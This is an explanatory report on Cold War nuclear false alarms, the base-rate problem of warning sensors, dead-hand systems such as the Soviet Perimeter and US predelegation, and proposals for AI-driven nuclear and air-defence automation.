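A radar of this kind gave about 15 minutes of warning, and officers quickly understood that the report was false. They also had reason to doubt it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which no radar could have shown them.

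The high-confidence rule would have triggered in the first minute. The matching-screens rule might have too, because every post that received Thule's report would have displayed the same attack. The two-sensor rule would not have triggered, but only because the United States had no warning satellites of this kind until 1970. With only one type of sensor, it could not have triggered in a real attack either.

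### A test that looked like a war, November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) stresses that the pattern was realistic, with missiles heading for command centers, bombers and missile bases. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

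Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to Carter in a memo forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*. A simulated attack had entered the live warning display. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that the threat was formally judged spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

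Under the matching-screens rule, the missiles would have been launched in the first minute. The screens agreed because NORAD's computer had sent them all the same data. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault causes several supposedly independent checks to fail at once. The two-sensor rule would have prevented a launch throughout.

But if the rule had been "retaliate unless NORAD cancels the warning within five minutes", it would have triggered retaliation before the formal all-clear, by either account of the timing. Planners who fear that submarine-launched missiles could arrive in three to seven minutes have a reason to set such a deadline.

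NORAD never established that someone had loaded the wrong tape, although journalists reported it. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. On 5 and 6 March 1980, test data again entered the system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), once because software treated a simulated target as real and once because an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Officers were watching both tests, and no forces reacted. Within four months, test data had bypassed the safeguard in two ways that the people who wrote it had not foreseen.

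### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

The timeline of the 3 June 1980 alarm is the easiest to follow because of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 missiles, quickly rising to 200. Other posts: none | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
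| Under 2 | | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, and soon 220 more that had supposedly landed already | The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD constantly sent the other posts filler messages to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no attack.

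Several things contradicted the alarm. The sensors showed nothing, the posts disagreed with each other, and the numbers changed in a way that fitted no plausible attack. There was also no damage from the 220 missiles that had reportedly landed.

A computer following the two-sensor rule would not have launched at any point. One following the matching-screens rule would have waited twelve minutes, while only SAC's screen showed missiles, and then fired when the Pentagon's screen showed them too, unless the rule also required the numbers to agree. The matching-screens rule would have done worse on 28 May, when the same device produced a smaller alarm, because a computer following it could have fired before anyone reached a telephone. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the backup post's screen showed 9,000.

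SAC's response is good evidence that limits prevent escalation. Its duty officer had a standing instruction to alert the crews on any sign of attack, without waiting for verification. The instruction covered only getting aircraft ready to escape, and no SAC bomber taxied. NORAD and SAC then improved the rules by changing the format of the filler messages and requiring SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. A computer could easily make that comparison.

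Other parts of the response were less reassuring. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the conference had started the procedure. An automatic check that engineers installed after 3 June did not detect the same fault on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Soviet observers might also have taken these precautions for preparations to attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether alerts on each side could set off a chain reaction, a US defense official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Pentagon knew its own multiple, in the previous section's terms, but not that of the Soviet Union.

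### Five missiles, September 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites were designed to avoid false alarms. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that they viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds would interfere less. Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system reported several missile launches.

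Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the monitoring bunker, did not report the alarm as a real attack. He later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The system was also new, having entered service the year before.

Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Forden thinks the alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes.

If the rule had accepted a satellite report as confirmation, it would have triggered a launch within the first minutes. The two-sensor rule would have had to wait until missiles could rise above the Soviet radars' horizon. If those radars gave about as much warning as their American equivalents, roughly half the available time would have passed before they could contradict the satellite. The rule would then have prevented a launch. A government that feared losing its leaders while it waited might not have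 accepted the delay.

### A rocket that was really there, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket, which climbed to nearly 930 miles, looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American Trident submarine, sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his nuclear briefcase, a device for consulting his military advisers.

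The radars correctly detected a rocket flying roughly as such a missile would, and only the guess about its purpose was wrong. Under the high-confidence rule, Russia might have fired within minutes, and more radars would only have strengthened the case for firing. Forden's estimate that the whole alarm lasted less than ten minutes applies here too.

Russia also had satellites watching the missile fields in the continental United States. Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no mass launch, which is a reasonable inference but not a record of what Yeltsin saw. If the two-sensor rule required the satellites to see launches from those fields, it would not have been satisfied. But a submarine missile would not have come from there, so the absence of launches could rule out a large attack from land but not the single blinding shot that the operators feared.

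A notice had gone out before the launch. It could have stopped an automated response only if somebody had entered it into the system.

### How often it happened

Hart and Goldwater published counts for each level of conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit of NORAD's computers by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists one more threat assessment conference than they counted.

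| Level | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 (GAO: 3) |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences should not be counted as false alarms, because they dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with changes to the sensors. The possible threats are closer to what most people mean by a false alarm, and they occurred about once every five days in 1979 and more often in 1980. Roughly one in 37 went up to the senior officers. No alarm had led to a missile attack conference by the time of the senators' report.

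The GAO's and the senators' lists both include an old rocket body falling from orbit in October 1979, the simulated attack that November, a real Soviet training launch in March 1980 and the faulty chip on 3 June. Only the GAO includes the 6 June alarm. The senators are probably right to leave it out, because the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says the alarm stayed below the level these lists cover, and Brown's account agrees.

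The number of false alarms in this period was not unusual. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a threat assessment call on 21 June 1978 as the third that year. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake. NORAD staff told the senators that equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

### Why most alarms are false

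A sensor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, about 2,700 years, we should expect one attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that a particular alarm is real is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

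Now add a second sensor of the same quality whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first, and act only when both raise an alarm. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and both sensors would catch about 98 of them. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once. The chance that a double alarm is real is

98 / (98 + 1) ≈ 99%

This is the best argument for the two-sensor rule, and it shows how much a well-chosen parameter can do. But it assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose that a single fault, such as a bad computer that handles data from both sensors, fools both once in 100,000 days. Over 100 million days that adds 1,000 false double alarms, and the chance becomes

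98 / (98 + 1 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

A third sensor would not help if the same fault could trigger it too. To bring the chance back up to 90%, engineers would have to make the shared fault about a hundred times rarer, or about once in 27,000 years, which no one can demonstrate by testing. In November 1979 and again in May and June 1980, shared faults affected anyone who relied only on NORAD's processed data.

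The rate of one false alarm in 10,000 days is also optimistic. If we count only the four threat assessment conferences in Hart and Goldwater's list, NORAD had a false alarm about every 137 days. At that rate, with the same chance of attack and the same 99% detection, about one alarm in 7,000 would be real.

If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the single sensor in the example is about 91% likely to be real. A threshold that is sensible during a standoff is therefore reckless in calm times. Whoever writes the rule has to estimate in advance how likely war will be on the day an alarm comes, whereas a leader can make that estimate on the day.

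### Did people prevent a war?

People usually conclude from these cases that human judgement prevented nuclear war. Petrov's case is the best-known example. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert.

Petrov's part may have been smaller than the legend suggests. The account of his decision rests largely on interviews he gave years later. A report from his bunker would still have had to pass through senior officers and the political leadership, and Soviet radars would have shown no missiles. Forden suggests that commanders may have been unwilling to start a war based on data from a new and unique system.

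If Petrov, the officer who knew the satellites best, had mistakenly confirmed the alarm, others would have had less time to decide and found their doubts harder to defend. He probably reduced the danger, but it is unknown whether someone else would have prevented a launch if he had not.

Petrov's reasoning could be written as a parameter, such as "ignore any attack of fewer than 50 missiles". That rule would have correctly dismissed the 1983 alarm but not the one in November 1979, when American screens showed a full-scale raid. Checking the satellites exposed the error in 1979, but in 1983 the satellite was the source of the error. Petrov and the American officers could each choose the test that suited the situation, while a programmer would have had to think of both in advance. Forden suspects that the Soviet Union might have launched if sunlight had caused the satellite to report hundreds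 of missiles.

An alarm on 3 October 1979 is better evidence for human judgement, because *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) described it that same day. At four in the morning, a single West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Strictly speaking, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started an emergency call to Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it, saw that no second radar had confirmed the track, and waited until the predicted time of impact had passed. The officer kept the alarm from going higher by not following the procedure.

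People can also push toward escalation. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski one night with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom reported that other sensors showed nothing. Gates places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the November alarm came in mid-morning. Brzezinski changed his mind because of data from a second source, which a computer could have checked sooner.

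Officials disagreed about how close these incidents came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, since many steps remained before any bomber could attack. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements may be true, because a premature reaction can fall far short of war. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

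The five cases alone can't settle the question, because only averted disasters are available for study. If one had ended in nuclear war, historians probably wouldn't be comparing it with the other four. Even without that bias, five cases are too few. If each alarm had a 45% chance of ending in a launch, all five would still end without one about one time in twenty. Nobody thinks the real chance was that high, but that judgment rests on what is known about the checks, and the five outcomes add little support for it.

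Relying on people also creates a risk that they will dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who were so good at dismissing bad data could have recognised a real attack that began with bad data. Brown shared the worry and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one.

### Newer sensors and AI

Improvements have removed some specific causes of false alarms. After 1983 the Soviet Union put satellites into a different orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. The United States spent $16 million on a separate test facility to keep simulated attacks out of the live system. NORAD had requested a similar facility before the November 1979 alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

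Better equipment can also cause new errors. The radar at Thule raised a false alarm because it was powerful enough to pick up echoes from the moon. Only a few years earlier, engineers had considered it remarkable to get any radar echo from the moon. By April 1961, such echoes had become "numerous and powerful", according to the Pentagon's research office (DDRE, 1961).

No comparable official count seems to be public for today's sensors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overall false-alarm rate has fallen. The base-rate example suggests looking at faults the sensors share. If each of the two sensors gave false alarms ten times less often but the shared fault stayed the same, a double alarm would still be real only about 9% of the time.

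There is even less evidence on AI, and Erskine and Miller describe their own 2026 forecast of its role in decisions about war as speculative. AI could certainly help with what officers did in 1979 and 1980, which was to notice within a minute that the screens did not match the sensor data. CSIS's argument that a system trained on past events should treat war as unlikely is also strong here, because the base rate of war is low.

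There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. They might well use as many attacks as quiet days so that the software learns to tell them apart. If they did, a detector as good as the sensor in the example would report 99.99% confidence in an alarm that has a 1% chance of being genuine at the real rate of attacks. Developers can correct for this, but only by entering their own estimate of how likely war is.

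Software trained on simulated attacks would also struggle to reject a simulated attack that leaked into the live system, as one did in November 1979. If a single AI model combines the satellite and radar data, an error in that model can undermine both sensors at once. The two-sensor rule would be safer if the satellite and the radar each had their own software, built by different developers and trained on different data, and if officers could still see each sensor's readings.

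## Dead-hand systems and authority to retaliate given in advance

The computers in the nuclear false alarms could only warn people. During the Cold War, both superpowers also prepared for an attack that would kill the leaders who were supposed to receive the warning. To deter a nuclear attack, a country must be able to retaliate, which requires missiles that survive, a person with the authority to launch them, and a way to get the order to the missiles. An enemy that cannot destroy a thousand missiles in hardened silos may still be able to kill a few dozen leaders in one city. Strategists call an attack on the leadership a *decapitation strike*.

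Soviet officials had specific reasons to fear that an American first strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. In Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, describes the normal process for retaliating. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, the order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds and the missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready, leaving less than three minutes before impact. American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow in about six minutes, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, so the leaders might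 have died before they finished deciding.

A government can authorize retaliation in advance in case its leaders are killed or cut off. A *dead hand* is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if that happens. *Predelegation* gives human commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In both cases, the limits have to work without help from the person who set them.

### How Perimeter works

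The best-known dead hand is the Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The main accounts are Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the journalist David Hoffman's interview with Daily Kos (2009) about his book on the subject, and Barrett's RAND study *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016). They differ on details but describe much the same sequence.

1. **Activation.** The system normally stays off. In a crisis, the general staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that otherwise stop lower ranks from launching missiles.
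2. **Explosions.** Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear blast.
3. **Loss of contact.** The system checks its links to the general staff. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, said that if a link survived and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system would assume that someone with authority was still alive and shut down.
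4. **The duty crew.** If the links are dead, the decision falls to three or four officers in a concrete sphere deep underground. Hoffman says they have a checklist: the switch is on, contact has gone, and there is evidence of nuclear strikes.
5. **Command rockets.** The crew launches rockets that carry radio transmitters. For about 30 minutes these fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders, and the missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

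Switching Perimeter on delegates the authority to retaliate, which the system uses if it detects both a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications. These accounts describe no limit on the size of the retaliation, and Korobushin said the system would launch every missile left in the arsenal. Its sensors also cannot identify the attacker, because they measure only light and pressure.

### How automatic it is

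The strongest evidence is a pair of long-range Soviet missile launches, 40 minutes apart, that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. Blair, a former launch officer for American missiles, worked out the connection by interviewing US officials and Russians who had designed and operated the system. The general staff had activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

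If Blair is right, the exercise showed that a command rocket could launch a missile by remote control. It could not show that the sensors worked, because no nuclear bomb had gone off and the general staff was alive to start the exercise. The public evidence about what would trigger the system comes mostly from interviews, and the witnesses disagree.

In 1993, Blair described the system as highly automated, with a small team needed only for "certain mechanical procedures". The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but possible, and Blair later called the system semi-automatic. Hoffman says Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but dropped it as too risky. Yarynich called the officers in the sphere a "last layer of sanity", and the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig also says a launch needs a human decision.

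The Pentagon's interviews, which the National Security Archive published in 2009, contain a sharper contradiction. In December 1992 Korobushin said that the sensors would trigger the rockets and there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed the sensor trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it and it "was never realized". Surikov added that Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who by this account had helped to stop the device he later described as working. Both records are summaries based on notes, so neither preserves the speakers' exact words.

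Most of the testimony is consistent if the command rockets and the automatic trigger were separate projects. On this reading, which is probably the best one, the Soviet Union built and tested the rockets but left officers to decide whether to fire them. Another senior General Staff officer gave the same interviewers a similar account, saying that planners had rejected the automatic trigger because it could start a nuclear war by accident. This reading counts against the claim that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation, because the planners could have set any conditions they liked for an automatic launch and still wanted a person to make the final decision.

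It is less clear how much the officer in Perimeter's bunker could control. Barrett points out that the officer would have little information beyond the system's own readings. Petrov could at least ask why anyone would attack with only five missiles. Perimeter's crew would be in the loop but would lack the information that meaningful human control requires.

Less is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, said it was operational. In 2018 a retired general, Viktor Yesin, warned that the system might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which it did the following year. In August 2025 President Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to move after Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the dead hand in an online quarrel. None of these statements includes details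 about the sensors, the crew or whether Russia has added AI.

### A reason to wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a mistaken launch. In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another Russian specialist, Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, say it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. Without a dead hand, a leader who receives a doubtful warning must either launch at once, perhaps because of a false alarm, or wait and perhaps lose the chance to retaliate. With one, the leader can switch it on and wait. The system does nothing if the warning is false, because no bomb goes off, but it retaliates if the attack is real, even if the leader is dead.

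Past false alarms are a good argument for setting the right threshold. None of the five best-known nuclear false alarms involved an explosion, so none could have met Perimeter's conditions. A rule that fired on confirmed warning would have been much more dangerous.

Other testimony supports Yarynich's picture of leaders under pressure. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their forces to absorb an attack and then respond, so they relied on striking first. Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side could have started a nuclear war, but said the main aim was to launch as soon as enemy missiles were detected. Barrett suggests that Perimeter was meant to give Soviet generals an alternative to striking first or launching on warning. That would also explain its secrecy, because a secret system can reassure the generals who know about it even though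 it cannot deter a foreign enemy.

Whether Perimeter makes an accidental war less likely depends on how likely it is to fire by mistake. Suppose that in a severe crisis a leader without Perimeter has a 1 in 100 chance of launching on a false warning, and that having it reduces this to 1 in 1,000. Perimeter then makes the crisis safer only if its own chance of firing by mistake is below 9 in 1,000, the amount by which it lowers the leader's. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Russia could supply real ones.

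Yarynich defended the system on the grounds that a leader can wait if retaliation is certain. But according to Beudot, who draws on Hoffman's book, Yarynich thought the duty officers might refuse to fire, since there would be little point once half the world was in ruins. Hoffman, however, expected a well-drilled crew to push the button. A greater chance of refusal makes a false trigger less dangerous, but it also gives a leader who knows about it less reason to wait.

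### How the conditions could come true by accident

Barrett examines the danger with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that would have to combine to cause it. Perimeter would launch by mistake only if the system worked, Russia believed it was in a crisis, someone decided to switch the system on, there were false signs of an American attack, and an operator let the launch proceed. The false signs would be an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of contact at about the same time.

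Requiring both an apparent nuclear explosion and a lost line to headquarters works well when the two have separate causes, as with the two-sensor rule for early warning. An exploding asteroid, for example, can produce light and a pressure wave like a bomb's. In October 1990, American satellites detected an asteroid exploding over the Pacific and registered it as a possible nuclear event. The Defense Department took months to identify it. According to Barrett, about eight asteroids a year explode with a force of at least one kiloton. If they arrive at random, one should explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 24,000 in any one month of crisis. If the line to headquarters is down 1% of the time, the chance of both together is 1 in 2.4 million. An asteroid also leaves no radiation for the sensors to detect.

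Barrett's other case is much more troubling. Russia and NATO are in a standoff, the general staff has switched Perimeter on, and heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The second bomb sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The officer inside has felt the blast but knows nothing about Washington. The console indicates Russia is under nuclear attack, and the officer has an hour to launch at the United States.

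Here one bomb produces both signs, which is a common-cause failure. This case is harder for defenders of the claim than a sensor error, because there really was a nuclear explosion and the line was dead. The system would have stayed within every limit and still helped to start a nuclear war against a country that had not attacked.

A programmer could add a condition, such as a minimum of 20 explosions, which would rule out the terrorist bomb and the asteroid. But a decapitation strike might need only a handful of warheads, and an enemy who learned the number could stay below it. Raising the threshold to prevent a false launch therefore weakens the guarantee of retaliation that lets a leader wait.

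The most useful limit on the system is probably that it stays off in calm times. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger it, he answered that the system was not on. But the general staff would switch it on when cyberattacks and overloaded lines were most likely to cut communications, and when the officers in the bunker most expected an attack. Barrett says that an attack by another country, such as China, could also combine explosions with damage to communications. Russian policy may increase the danger. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, Russian military doctrine allowed a nuclear first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command systems.

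### Authority for generals

The United States gave similar authority to people. More of the evidence for the US case comes from official documents, which Feaver and Geers describe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017). President Eisenhower's instructions, based on an authorisation of 22 May 1957, allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when there was clearly no time for the president or a lawful stand-in to decide. From Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

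Feaver and Geers mention several situations that the authority covered at one time or another:

- **Air defence.** Commanders could fire nuclear-tipped missiles at attacking aircraft, mainly over the United States and Canada.
- **An invasion of Western Europe.** During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked.
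- **A dead or missing president.** A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response if the president had been killed or could not be found.

The commanders could act only in an emergency and within their instructions, and only until a president could take charge again. Eisenhower reluctantly agreed to the policy, wrote parts of the instructions himself, and asked for briefings to make sure the commanders all understood them the same way.

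That worry was reasonable, because the limits depended on words like "urgency" and "clearly". In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. His threshold was preparation for an attack, which is much easier to mistake than an attack itself. A broken telephone line might also put a president out of contact for ten minutes, and the commander would have to judge whether that was long enough to justify acting without orders.

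The Furtherance plan had a worse problem, which could have arisen even if commanders read it correctly. The full response called for strikes on both the Soviet Union and China, so a commander who followed the plan after a Soviet attack could have brought China into a nuclear war in which it had no part. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against either country alone and keeping the reply to a conventional attack non-nuclear. This is some of the clearest documentary evidence against assuming that people foresee what their limits permit, because serious officials had plenty of time to think when they wrote this plan for using nuclear weapons. It also shows the value of review, since the advisers noticed the problem before anyone had to use the plan.

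Feaver and Geers describe the underlying difficulty as a conflict among three aims: nuclear weapons must always work when a president wants them, must never go off without authority, and must stay under civilian control. Predelegation makes the first aim easier to meet and the other two harder. A commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look valid to all subordinates.

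*False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the Soviet Union's first ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads. A separate organisation would have had to take the warheads out of storage, move them and fit them. This physical safeguard meant that no rocket commander could have launched a nuclear attack alone, but a surprise attack might have hit before the warheads reached the missiles.

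A general has one clear advantage over a dead hand: he or she can use information that nobody put in the instructions. In 1960, for example, a general could consider that Khrushchev was in New York. But a general, unlike a sensor, can also be angry or eager to strike first. It is unclear whether any American commander has advance authority to retaliate today. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of this authority in 1976, but Blair believed that versions of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

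### Automatic replies to cyberattack

Feaver and Geers compare nuclear predelegation with defence against cyberattack. Like a nuclear attack, a cyberattack is fast, full of surprises and hard for political leaders to understand, and it can leave even less time to respond. Malicious code may do its damage before a local commander has gathered any evidence, so the software itself needs authority to respond, not only the commander.

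They would grant it readily for defence, since a program that isolates malicious code does not need to know who sent it.

Striking back is different, mainly because the defender may not know whom to strike. A missile's path shows where it was launched, but hackers route their attacks through other people's computers in several countries. When malicious code got into US military networks in 2008, investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be sure which one. The Pentagon responded by banning USB flash drives, which had carried the code in. A program with authority to retaliate might have attacked an innocent country's computers.

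Limits are also harder to write for cyber operations than they were for Eisenhower's nuclear weapons. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so rules have to cover broad categories instead of particular attacks. In 2017, Feaver and Geers accepted that a brief chance to gather evidence might justify some authority to act outside one's own network, but they thought an aggressive counterattack would need so much human preparation that automatic authority would rarely help. That argument weakens as software takes over more of the preparation.

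### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They suggested an AI-based system, with responses decided beforehand, that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces in time.

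The proposal met strong opposition. Luke O'Brien rejected it on the same website the following month. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly supported military AI in general, said nuclear command was the one area where the Pentagon should hold back.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that a shorter warning time makes any procedure that depends on a president more fragile. But a system built to respond before the missiles land must act on warnings, which can be false alarms. Yarynich's argument for Perimeter is persuasive because Perimeter waits for explosions. The United States may also not need to respond so quickly, because its missile submarines at sea should survive a surprise attack and could retaliate hours later. Losing the president or a communications link would still be a problem, but a faster response would not fix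 it.

### Why secure forces may matter more than AI

The same reasoning is central to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), which argues that the more confident a state is in its *second-strike capability* (its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A confident state gains little from an automatic response and still risks an accident, while a state that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may accept that risk. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

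Perimeter fits this argument well, because the Soviet Union built it out of fear of decapitation. Eisenhower's instructions show that a large arsenal is not enough to create confidence. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but it still delegated authority because the president might die or lose contact. A secure force needs secure communications and line of command, as well as missiles that can survive an attack.

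Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international relations, likewise looks beyond AI in *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2024), arguing that AI's effects on nuclear stability depend on a wider group of non-nuclear technologies that can threaten nuclear forces. Missile defences, precise conventional missiles and better submarine tracking can make a state doubt that its weapons would survive. That state then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. AI can add to these pressures, but Zala thinks states could also use it to reduce them.

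A dead hand removes only one motive for a first strike. An enemy can no longer escape retaliation by killing the leaders, but it may still hope to do so by destroying the missiles. A dead hand deters only if some missiles would survive, so its value depends largely on whether AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. Horowitz doubts that it soon will, because a truck-mounted missile can move after it is detected and before a weapon arrives, and underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly through seawater. Horowitz also concedes that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear forces, so there is too little evidence to test the argument.

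If Horowitz is right, a government worried about a rival's dead hand should avoid making that rival feel vulnerable. Barrett makes a similar recommendation to the United States, which includes offering to let Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos. Russia could then confirm directly that no missiles had left them, and would have less reason to switch Perimeter on.

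## Accidents with automated air and missile defences

Automated air defences have fired missiles that hit the wrong aircraft, whereas no dead hand has ever fired. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of these accidents almost second by second. The accidents are the closest real cases of delegated force going wrong, although in most of them a person still had some part in the decision to fire.

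### How Aegis and Patriot sort what they detect

A radar *track* is a moving point with a position, a speed and a height. Radar operators on an Aegis cruiser in 1988 could not judge an aircraft's size from its track, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis and Patriot also use *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a coded radio signal that a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. A reply in Mode II suggests a military aircraft, any aircraft can reply in Mode III, and Mode IV is encrypted. No reply may mean an enemy, a missile or a broken transponder.

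Aegis crews load rules beforehand that tell the computer how to label tracks. One rule on the cruiser USS Vincennes gave the label "assumed enemy" to unidentified tracks above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Aegis can also fire by itself at tracks that meet criteria the crew has approved, but the crew can veto this. When the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, people authorised the launch step by step, and the captain turned a firing key. The ship's only working close-range anti-missile gun was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

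According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computer sorts tracks by their flight path and IFF response and displays the results as icons on a screen.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

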